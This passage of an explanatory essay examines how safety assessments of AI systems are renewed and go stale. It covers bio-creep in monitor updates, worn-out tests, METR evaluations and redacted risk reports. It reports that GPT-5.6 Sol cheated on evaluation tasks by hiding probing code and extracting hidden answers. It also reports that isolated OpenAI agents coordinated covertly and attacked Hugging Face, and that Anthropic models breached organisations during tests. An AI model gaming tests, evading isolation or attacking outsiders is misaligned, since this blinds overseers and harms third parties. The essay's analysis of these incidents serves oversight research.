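The company has to test the staff before it relies on them. If engineers repair the monitor, the testers also need new cases to test the repaired version, because the engineers will have used the 32 misses to fix it.

### How acceptable renewals add up to an unacceptable decline

A company can follow this procedure carefully every time and still end up with a much worse system. Suppose the company allows each new version of its monitor to catch one percentage point fewer harmful actions than the last. If the January version catches 99%, the version in use after ten renewals may catch only 89%. The miss rate would then have risen from 1% to 11%, although nobody had approved a loss of more than one point at any renewal.

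If the company compares each version with the January one instead, no version may catch less than 98%, however many renewals there are. The fixed limit of 2% on the miss rate has the same effect, as long as the test stays equally hard. If testers write easier cases each year, a monitor can get worse and still meet the limit. Keeping the January version and running it on the new cases would reveal this.

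Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can occur when they test each new drug only to show that it is not much worse than the previous one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined whether it could also happen to medical software whose manufacturer keeps updating it. They point out that the risk is higher than for drugs because new versions of software are quick and easy to release.

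One study simulated a diagnostic program and measured its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The simulated manufacturer proposed updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update was acceptable on its own, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower.

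In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives averages over 50 runs of each.

| What each update had to match | Approved versions, steady decline | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Approved versions, rise and fall | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 1 | 78.8% | 1 | 69.7% |
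| The last approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| The original version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Every earlier approved version | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing only with the last version allowed a loss of about seven points, and specificity fell by almost as much. Feng and colleagues designed that simulation to provoke bio-creep, so it does not show how often real manufacturers would cause it. But a manufacturer could cause it without bad intentions. Feng and colleagues mention simplifying a program to make it cheaper, or repeatedly fitting it too closely to its training data.

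Comparing only with the original worked well in the first simulation but badly in the second, where the original was so weak that a version could lose most of the later improvements and still pass. For the coding company, a monitor that misses 2% could replace an improved one that misses 0.5% and still pass the comparison with January. The best protection in these simulations was to compare each update with every earlier approved version, using a procedure that also limits the number of wrong approvals over time.

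This caution slows down real improvements. In a simulation where every proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures, sensitivity over the period averaged 75.3% under the strictest rule, 77.1% when proposals were compared with the last version, and 79.0% when the simulated regulator approved everything.

The strict rule also fails if patients change in ways that alter which version is better. In a simulation of such changes, it averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for leaving the original in place. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the earlier procedures control errors only when all the data come from one unchanging distribution. Feng and colleagues suggest having experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and an automatic procedure handle updates in between.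 This combination of partial re-tests and a regular full one seems a good model for other AI systems.

### Changes agreed with the FDA in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get some updates to medical software authorised in advance. A manufacturer includes a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. It followed a December 2024 version.

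A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. Suitable changes include retraining on more data to improve accuracy, or accepting the same kind of image from another make of scanner. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, including the results a new version must achieve. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the device with each change to those of the unmodified device, and covers how the changes interact and their combined effect.

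This last part addresses bio-creep directly, because five individually harmless changes may cause harm in combination. But the manufacturer writes the impact assessment before making the changes, so it is a forecast. Only the tests in the protocol can show what the updates have done, and the value of those tests depends on which earlier versions the updated system has to match.

The ordinary rules apply to any change that isn't in the plan or that the manufacturer doesn't carry out according to the protocol. Under those rules, the manufacturer generally needs a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding this and example scenarios. Suppose a device warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. A plan could include retraining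 it to give fewer false alarms, but is not meant to cover a new purpose, such as predicting instability hours ahead.

The coding company could write a similar plan for its monitor. The plan might allow retraining on newly found harmful actions, provided that each version misses at most 2% of 2,000 fresh cases and is not clearly worse than any earlier version. It would not cover new tools for the agent. Like the FDA's plans, it would govern only changes that the company makes. If programmers start using the agent differently, the plan would not require a test unless it also includes monitoring.

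### Tests that have worn out

Repeating the January test in June assumes that the test still works. Tests also go out of date, commonly because the answers have leaked, the attack methods are old, models recognise the test, or scores are too close to the maximum.

Answers leak when test cases end up in a model's training data. Suppose the supplier has trained a new version of the monitor on the company's January cases. The new version misses 2 of 400 January cases and 16 of 400 new cases of the same kind, so the January cases give a miss rate of 0.5% when the real rate is about 4%. Testers can find a leak by making this comparison, and can delay the next one by keeping some cases private and replacing part of the set at every renewal. Leaks are especially misleading in tests of safeguards, because they make the safeguard look better than it is. In a test for a dangerous ability, a leak makes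 the model look more dangerous, which is usually a less harmful mistake.

A set of known attacks becomes a worse test over time, even if it stays secret, because engineers repair the system against each attack in the set while outsiders move on to other methods. The old set is still useful for checking that the repairs work. To learn how well the system resists attack now, the company needs skilled people to look for new methods, and it should record how long they take. If they needed 40 hours to find a way past the monitor in January and need six in June, the monitor has become easier to get past, even if it stops every attack in the old set.

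A model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. A test also can't distinguish between two models that both solve nearly every task. METR encountered both problems in its 2026 work, along with cheating.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that its improved task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra described the effect on the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set has few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long people would take on them.

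### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software for running agents. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR scored these cheating attempts.

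| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years.

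Each way of scoring an attempt that exploits a loophole has a problem. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving it out removed METR's data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

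METR relied instead on scores from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This was probably the best available judgement, but it is weaker than a new measurement. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under assessment. The trend indicates what to expect of a typical new model, so it can't be used to detect that a particular model has jumped ahead, which is one purpose of a re-check.

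METR also observed that the model was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured because the cheating was obvious and OpenAI had reported incidents from its own use of the model, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. But METR warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might simply have learned to avoid detection. A better result at the next re-check would therefore be hard to interpret. METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't settle the question, because assessors would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

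### Replacing a worn-out test

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update whose title describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

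Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On tasks that a computer can check, models were still improving exponentially.

Longer and more open-ended tasks let a test measure more capable models, and a model can't cheat a human judge simply by finding a bug in an automatic checker. But human judges are slow and may disagree, and METR's staff already have hopes about what a useful evaluation looks like. A company that switches to such a test should run both the old and new tests on at least one model, because otherwise it can't tell whether a different score comes from the model or the test.

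Another option is to use tasks from real work, whose answers nobody could have leaked. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain specialised code.

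In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks like METR's greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, because tasks with a clear right answer are unusually tidy. This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of performance at work, but a weaker reason to relax an assessment of dangerous abilities, where assessors want to know what a model can do under favourable conditions. Success rates at work also depend on which tasks people give to agents. If staff give harder tasks to better agents, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents improve.

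### Signs of an empty renewal

Someone can renew an assessment with a new date and signature without really re-checking it. Unchanged text is one sign of this. If the company's June report still lists only the January tools, whoever renewed it can't have compared it with the agent. The wording can stay the same where nothing has changed, but the dates and test-case counts should be new.

A lack of new data is a more reliable sign, and readers can spot it from the assessment window. If a June report relies on evidence from January, the company has renewed the conclusion without retesting it. Rerunning the saved January cases in June would change the date on the evidence but add little new information.

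The assessors should also have stated in advance what result would lead them to refuse renewal, and that result has to be a realistic possibility. Suppose the company tests 50 harmful actions and renews if the monitor misses three or fewer. A monitor with a true miss rate of 4%, twice the 2% limit, would pass 86% of the time, so this criterion would rarely lead to a refusal.

The last sign is an assessor who gains from approval. A team that renews the assessment of a system it built clearly has this interest, but an outside assessor who needs the company's goodwill for the next job has a similar one. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should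 not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its AI development was moving. They collected a lot of new data, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the public report. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that METR admitted readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Mother Jones contrasts such arrangements, in which companies decide who gets access, with bank examiners, who are much more independent.

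Even if no regulator can demand access, a company can reduce the pressure on its assessors. It can settle their fee, access and right to publish before testing starts, and promise to release their decision whether it is an approval or a refusal.

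## Dated assessments of frontier AI compared with what followed

Three published assessments of frontier AI are now old enough to compare with later events. The first covers a single OpenAI model and the six months after it, the second covers the agents that four companies used internally in early 2026, and the third covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026.

An assessment held if later evidence agrees with its claim for the period and conditions it named, and failed if that evidence contradicts it. Claims that a catastrophe is unlikely often can't be scored this way because a few months without one, like the self-driving car's clean record, give little help in telling a small risk from a larger one. Checking the measurable steps in the argument, such as how capable the models became, is more useful.

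### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the next six months

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, over two weeks in November 2025 and published the evaluation the same month. Testing began on 4 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test, so METR took its main results from tests run after that warning. It sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November.

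METR looked at two developments that it considers likely steps towards AI systems taking control from people. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other is *rogue replication*, the ability of AI systems to obtain and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and to avoid shutdown. METR concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely to reach either point in the next six months, and that the risk of a takeover by such models was therefore very low. It did not assess misuse, or whether the model would sabotage work inside OpenAI.

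The main evidence was the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR had the model attempt 170 software tasks and fitted a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^k).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and k describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated H at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, which makes k about 0.82. On this curve, the model would complete about 69% of one-hour tasks and 16% of 20-hour tasks.

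METR also tested the model and an earlier version of it on two projects that METR thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours. All ten attempts failed. If each attempt had a 16% chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in six, so this result is consistent with the curve but is a weak test of it.

### From under three hours to a worst case of 13

To project the horizon forward, METR resampled its data. Each resample gave slightly different estimates of the model's horizon and of how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. METR extended each growth rate forward, backdating the start by 60 days because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally before the release. Its worst case for each future date was the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

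The worst case is about five times the November estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. With the 60-day shift, the projection covers about seven months, so the model's horizon would have to double every three months to reach the worst case from that estimate. If the true starting point was the top of the confidence interval, doubling every six months would be enough. The worst case therefore allows for both fast progress and a November estimate that was too low.

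METR treated 20 hours as its upper bound and thought that most other projection methods would give less. It considered even 20 hours too low for either danger. The 80% horizon would probably be about four times shorter, and agents had generally done worse in messy real work than on benchmarks. A tenfold speed-up would also require almost complete automation of engineering, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.

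The conclusion depended on the trend not breaking, for example through an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. It also depended on OpenAI's assurances, including that the company had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had shared any known techniques that drastically improved performance, and was not relying on the model for critical safety work. METR assumed these assurances were true but did not independently verify them. An outside reader therefore can't tell whether these conditions held in November, let alone in April.

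The trend-break condition also makes the projection harder to score. In its previous evaluation, of GPT-5, METR limited its claim to "incremental" development and defined that partly by how much the models improved. A large jump in capability would have fallen outside the claim instead of contradicting it. METR acknowledged this circularity and switched to a six-month period, but it still set no numerical thresholds for "exceptional" breakthroughs or "particularly large" increases in computing power. If an OpenAI model had reached 40 hours in April, METR could have said either that the projection had failed or that the trend had broken.

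### Whether the projection held

METR's June 2026 measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful comparison because OpenAI developed that model too. If OpenAI had the model internally 60 days before its evaluation, as METR's projection allows, the model also dates from about the right month. On METR's usual scoring, its time horizon is 11.3 hours, which is below both the worst case and the upper bound.

METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, which raised its estimates. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite and 3 hours 34 minutes in METR's January 2026 results on the new one. If other horizons rise by the same factor of about 1.56, the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes becomes about 21 hours, and the 20-hour bound becomes about 31. This conversion is rough, since the new suite may affect stronger models differently, but it suggests that the projection held by a wider margin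 than the raw figures show.

METR's projection held under the scoring rule it used in November 2025, but by June the estimates depended much more on how cheating attempts were scored. In November, counting these attempts as successes raised the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same change raised the estimate to over 270 hours, far beyond the projection's bound.

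The original task suite could not have settled the question either, because the upper bound was above the range in which the suite could give a clear result. METR estimated the longest horizon the suite could measure by constructing a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with seven problematic tasks excluded.

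METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That exceeds the April worst case for OpenAI, but it comes from a different developer's model on a different task suite, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The result doesn't refute METR's projection, which made no claim about Anthropic, but it shows why nobody should have used that projection as a limit for the whole industry.

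It is also unclear whether the trend broke. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability, including METR's time horizon, had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023 onwards. The speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which improved about two to three times as fast as other models. This makes a growth rate averaged over several years a doubtful guide to the next six months, though it is not a new break after METR's evaluation, since reasoning models already existed in November 2025.

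The capability projection therefore held on METR's usual scoring. The claim of very low takeover risk can't be scored to the same standard, but none of the later evidence cited here shows OpenAI's models reaching either of METR's two danger points before the six-month period ended in May 2026.

### Agents inside four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed companies instead of individual models. METR (2025) had planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a judgement about the industry. For the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

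METR's assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results on 19 May, according to its *Featured Research*. METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might try them, and opportunity is whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

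METR also warned that it expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to rise substantially in the coming months, so the finding might not hold for long.

The terms of the pilot affect how much readers can rely on the finding. The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact their non-public information. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of that information, so the public couldn't have known if another company had started the process and left. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

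### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a test of their cybersecurity skills.

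An independent investigation published by METR on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

The attack came 117 days after METR's assessment window closed, so it can't show directly what agents were able to do in March. It bears on METR's claims in different ways:

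- **Starting a rogue deployment.** People had started these agents for a test, but had not approved their coordination or the attack. This fits METR's claim that agents could act together without permission, and makes the concern behind it much less speculative.
- **Motive.** Agents don't need a long-term plan to escape human control in order to attack an outside company. An interest in how a test is scored can be enough, so assessors who look only for signs of such a plan could miss the problem.
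- **Robustness.** OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its agents as the probable source. That is weak evidence about how long such a deployment could survive, because nobody had yet tried to stop it, and OpenAI's response doesn't show how it would fare against a determined one.
- **Rising risk.** An attack involving hundreds of agents fits METR's expectation of a substantial change within months. One incident doesn't measure a trend, though, and it may reflect a badly isolated test as much as better models.

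Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Some of these tests therefore took place after METR's window closed but before METR published. A reader in May could not have known that one of the four participating companies had since had incidents relevant to the report.

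Later events have not contradicted METR's statement about February and March so far, but a stricter test is difficult because the companies have since changed both their models and their safeguards. The expectation that risk would rise looks correct, but the size of the increase can't be measured until METR or someone else repeats the same assessment. METR designed the assessment to be repeatable, and keeping some of the same tests would make the results easier to compare.

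The incident also has limited bearing on METR's claim about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it happened about two months after the six-month projection ended. Attacking a company during a test is also much easier than obtaining computers, keeping them running and evading shutdown. But no organisation should still have been relying on the November 2025 assessment in July, since the period it covered had ended.

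### Anthropic's models on 15 July

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a 186-page document in which Anthropic revealed Model 2, an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

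Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. It lists several limits to that judgement, including that models may hide their abilities better than Anthropic believes, that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. The second is a good example of a validity condition, because training a larger model would be a visible reason to check again.

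METR published two outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment section on 20 October, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call their review fairly light (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the result as criticism of the methodology but agreement that the risk was low.

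The section on automated research is harder to judge. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its AI development more closely. Wrongly concluding that the threshold has not been reached could therefore delay these safeguards, even if catastrophic risk is still low.

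*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) adds that Anthropic was less sure than before about the risk from automated research, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

The published wording seems to have sounded more certain than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A result this close to the limit doesn't support a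 firm statement in either direction, and "roughly two" would have been a better summary.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, supported Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from the 15 July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, so Anthropic's claim about the threshold remains unsettled.

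METR's more critical review of the February report appeared on 8 May, more than two months after the report. METR also published an updated version because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. This was useful, but people who relied on the February report in March and April had neither the criticism nor the revision.

### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

The review was part of METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

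The central measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic "has made roughly two years of historical progress over the last year."

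The interval covers only statistical uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first would mean that some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration never happened.

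METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the real factor could be near 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned progress on messier tasks may have accelerated less. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also mentions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

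Given these uncertainties, almost every range that METR considered includes the threshold of two. Whether the threshold was crossed may also depend on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, a factor of 1.9 is an acceleration of 0.9, of which AI contributed 0.72. The factor due to AI alone would then be about 1.7, and the total factor would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone doubled the rate. If the threshold counts only speed-ups caused by AI, METR's central estimate is below it, but the upper end of its range is well above it.

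People within METR also interpret the evidence differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying the threshold seemed to have been crossed. That is stronger than the official review's "plausible", but the review covered July, and she was writing in November, after Anthropic had trained better models.

Other figures for the speed-up at Anthropic vary widely because they measure different things.

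| What the figure compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Code that contributors merged per day in the second quarter of 2026, against 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Researchers' total output with and without coding agents, as estimated by Kwa | More than 2 times |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model in October, as staff reported it | About 12 times |
| Rate of progress on benchmarks since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 1.9 times |

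Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, derived his estimate from Anthropic's figure for merged code. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his approach. The first two rows differ because writing code is only part of a researcher's work. If it takes 60% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 47.5% as long, so the researcher is only about 2.1 times as fast overall.

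Infobae reports that METR considered the Anthropic staff's own estimates very weak evidence, partly because they came from informal polls that people answered with little thought. The estimates also show why a threshold needs an exact definition. In November 2025, METR had treated a more than tenfold speed-up of AI researchers as one of its danger points. Taken literally, the staff's answers exceed that threshold, but METR's own measurements of progress are far below it, because a person who finishes some tasks much faster may still have to wait for experiments, computing power or colleagues.

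Anthropic's progress appears to have broken from its trend in October 2025, about a month before METR assumed that OpenAI's would not. Nobody outside Anthropic could have confirmed the break at the time, and even a year later it was much clearer with the company's unreleased models included. Adding them raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that the rate hadn't changed apart from a single jump. An outside organisation that monitors only public models may therefore take months to notice that a "no trend break" condition has failed.

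### What readers can check

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis within weeks.

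The safety argument for the redactions has some merit. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the risk that METR is trying to measure. But readers can't judge whether each redaction was necessary, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the redactions whether or not they were. A partial solution would be to let a second independent team see the full evidence and publish whether it agrees with METR. This would keep the details private while reducing reliance on one organisation's judgement.

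Redactions also limit later re-checks. An outsider checking next year whether METR's finding still holds can repeat the benchmark comparison with public models, but not the analysis of internal data. METR saw no strong evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times during the investigation. Without the redacted analysis, readers can't tell which new facts should change the conclusion.

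### How old assessments are when they appear

The table gives the delay between the date each assessment refers to and its publication. In the first row, the delay starts on the date METR sent its draft to OpenAI. The last column shows how much a model's time horizon would grow during the delay if it doubled every four months, one of the two trends METR considered for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Assessment | Date it refers to | Publication | Delay | Growth in time horizon during the delay |
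|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 14 November 2025 | Later that month | At most 16 days | Up to 10% |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | 16 March 2026 | 19 May | 64 days | 44% |
| Anthropic's risk report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August | 30 days | 19% |
| METR's review of the misalignment section | 15 July 2026 | 20 October | 97 days | 74% |
| METR's review of the automated research section | 15 July 2026 | 5 November | 113 days | 90% |
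| METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration | 29 October 2026 | 5 November | 7 days | 4% |

How much a delay matters depends on how soon the conclusion could change. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 16-day delay was less than a tenth of the six months that METR's projection covered. The 64-day delay of the *Frontier Risk Report* is more serious, because METR expected substantial change within months. If "months" means three, about 70% of that time had passed before outsiders could read the warning.

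Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up was already close to two, so even a small change during the 30-day delay before publication could have taken it past the threshold. The delay would matter less if the estimate had been further from the threshold. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic had therefore trained two newer models by the time METR published its review of the July models.

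Part of the delay comes from checking more thoroughly. METR needed weeks to examine Anthropic's data, and its review of the automated research section drew on far more evidence than the quicker review on misalignment. But METR published the acceleration assessment a week after the work at Anthropic ended, so a long investigation doesn't have to be followed by a long wait. Assessors who expect a longer wait could publish a short, dated warning as soon as they find something important and give the full argument later.

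A validity period should start on the date the evidence refers to, not the day of publication. Counted this way, if METR had given the *Frontier Risk Report* a six-month validity period, only about four months would have been left when it was published. Re-checking schedules also need to account for faster progress. If Anthropic is now improving its models at 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, six months between its risk reports cover as much progress as more than 11 months did then.
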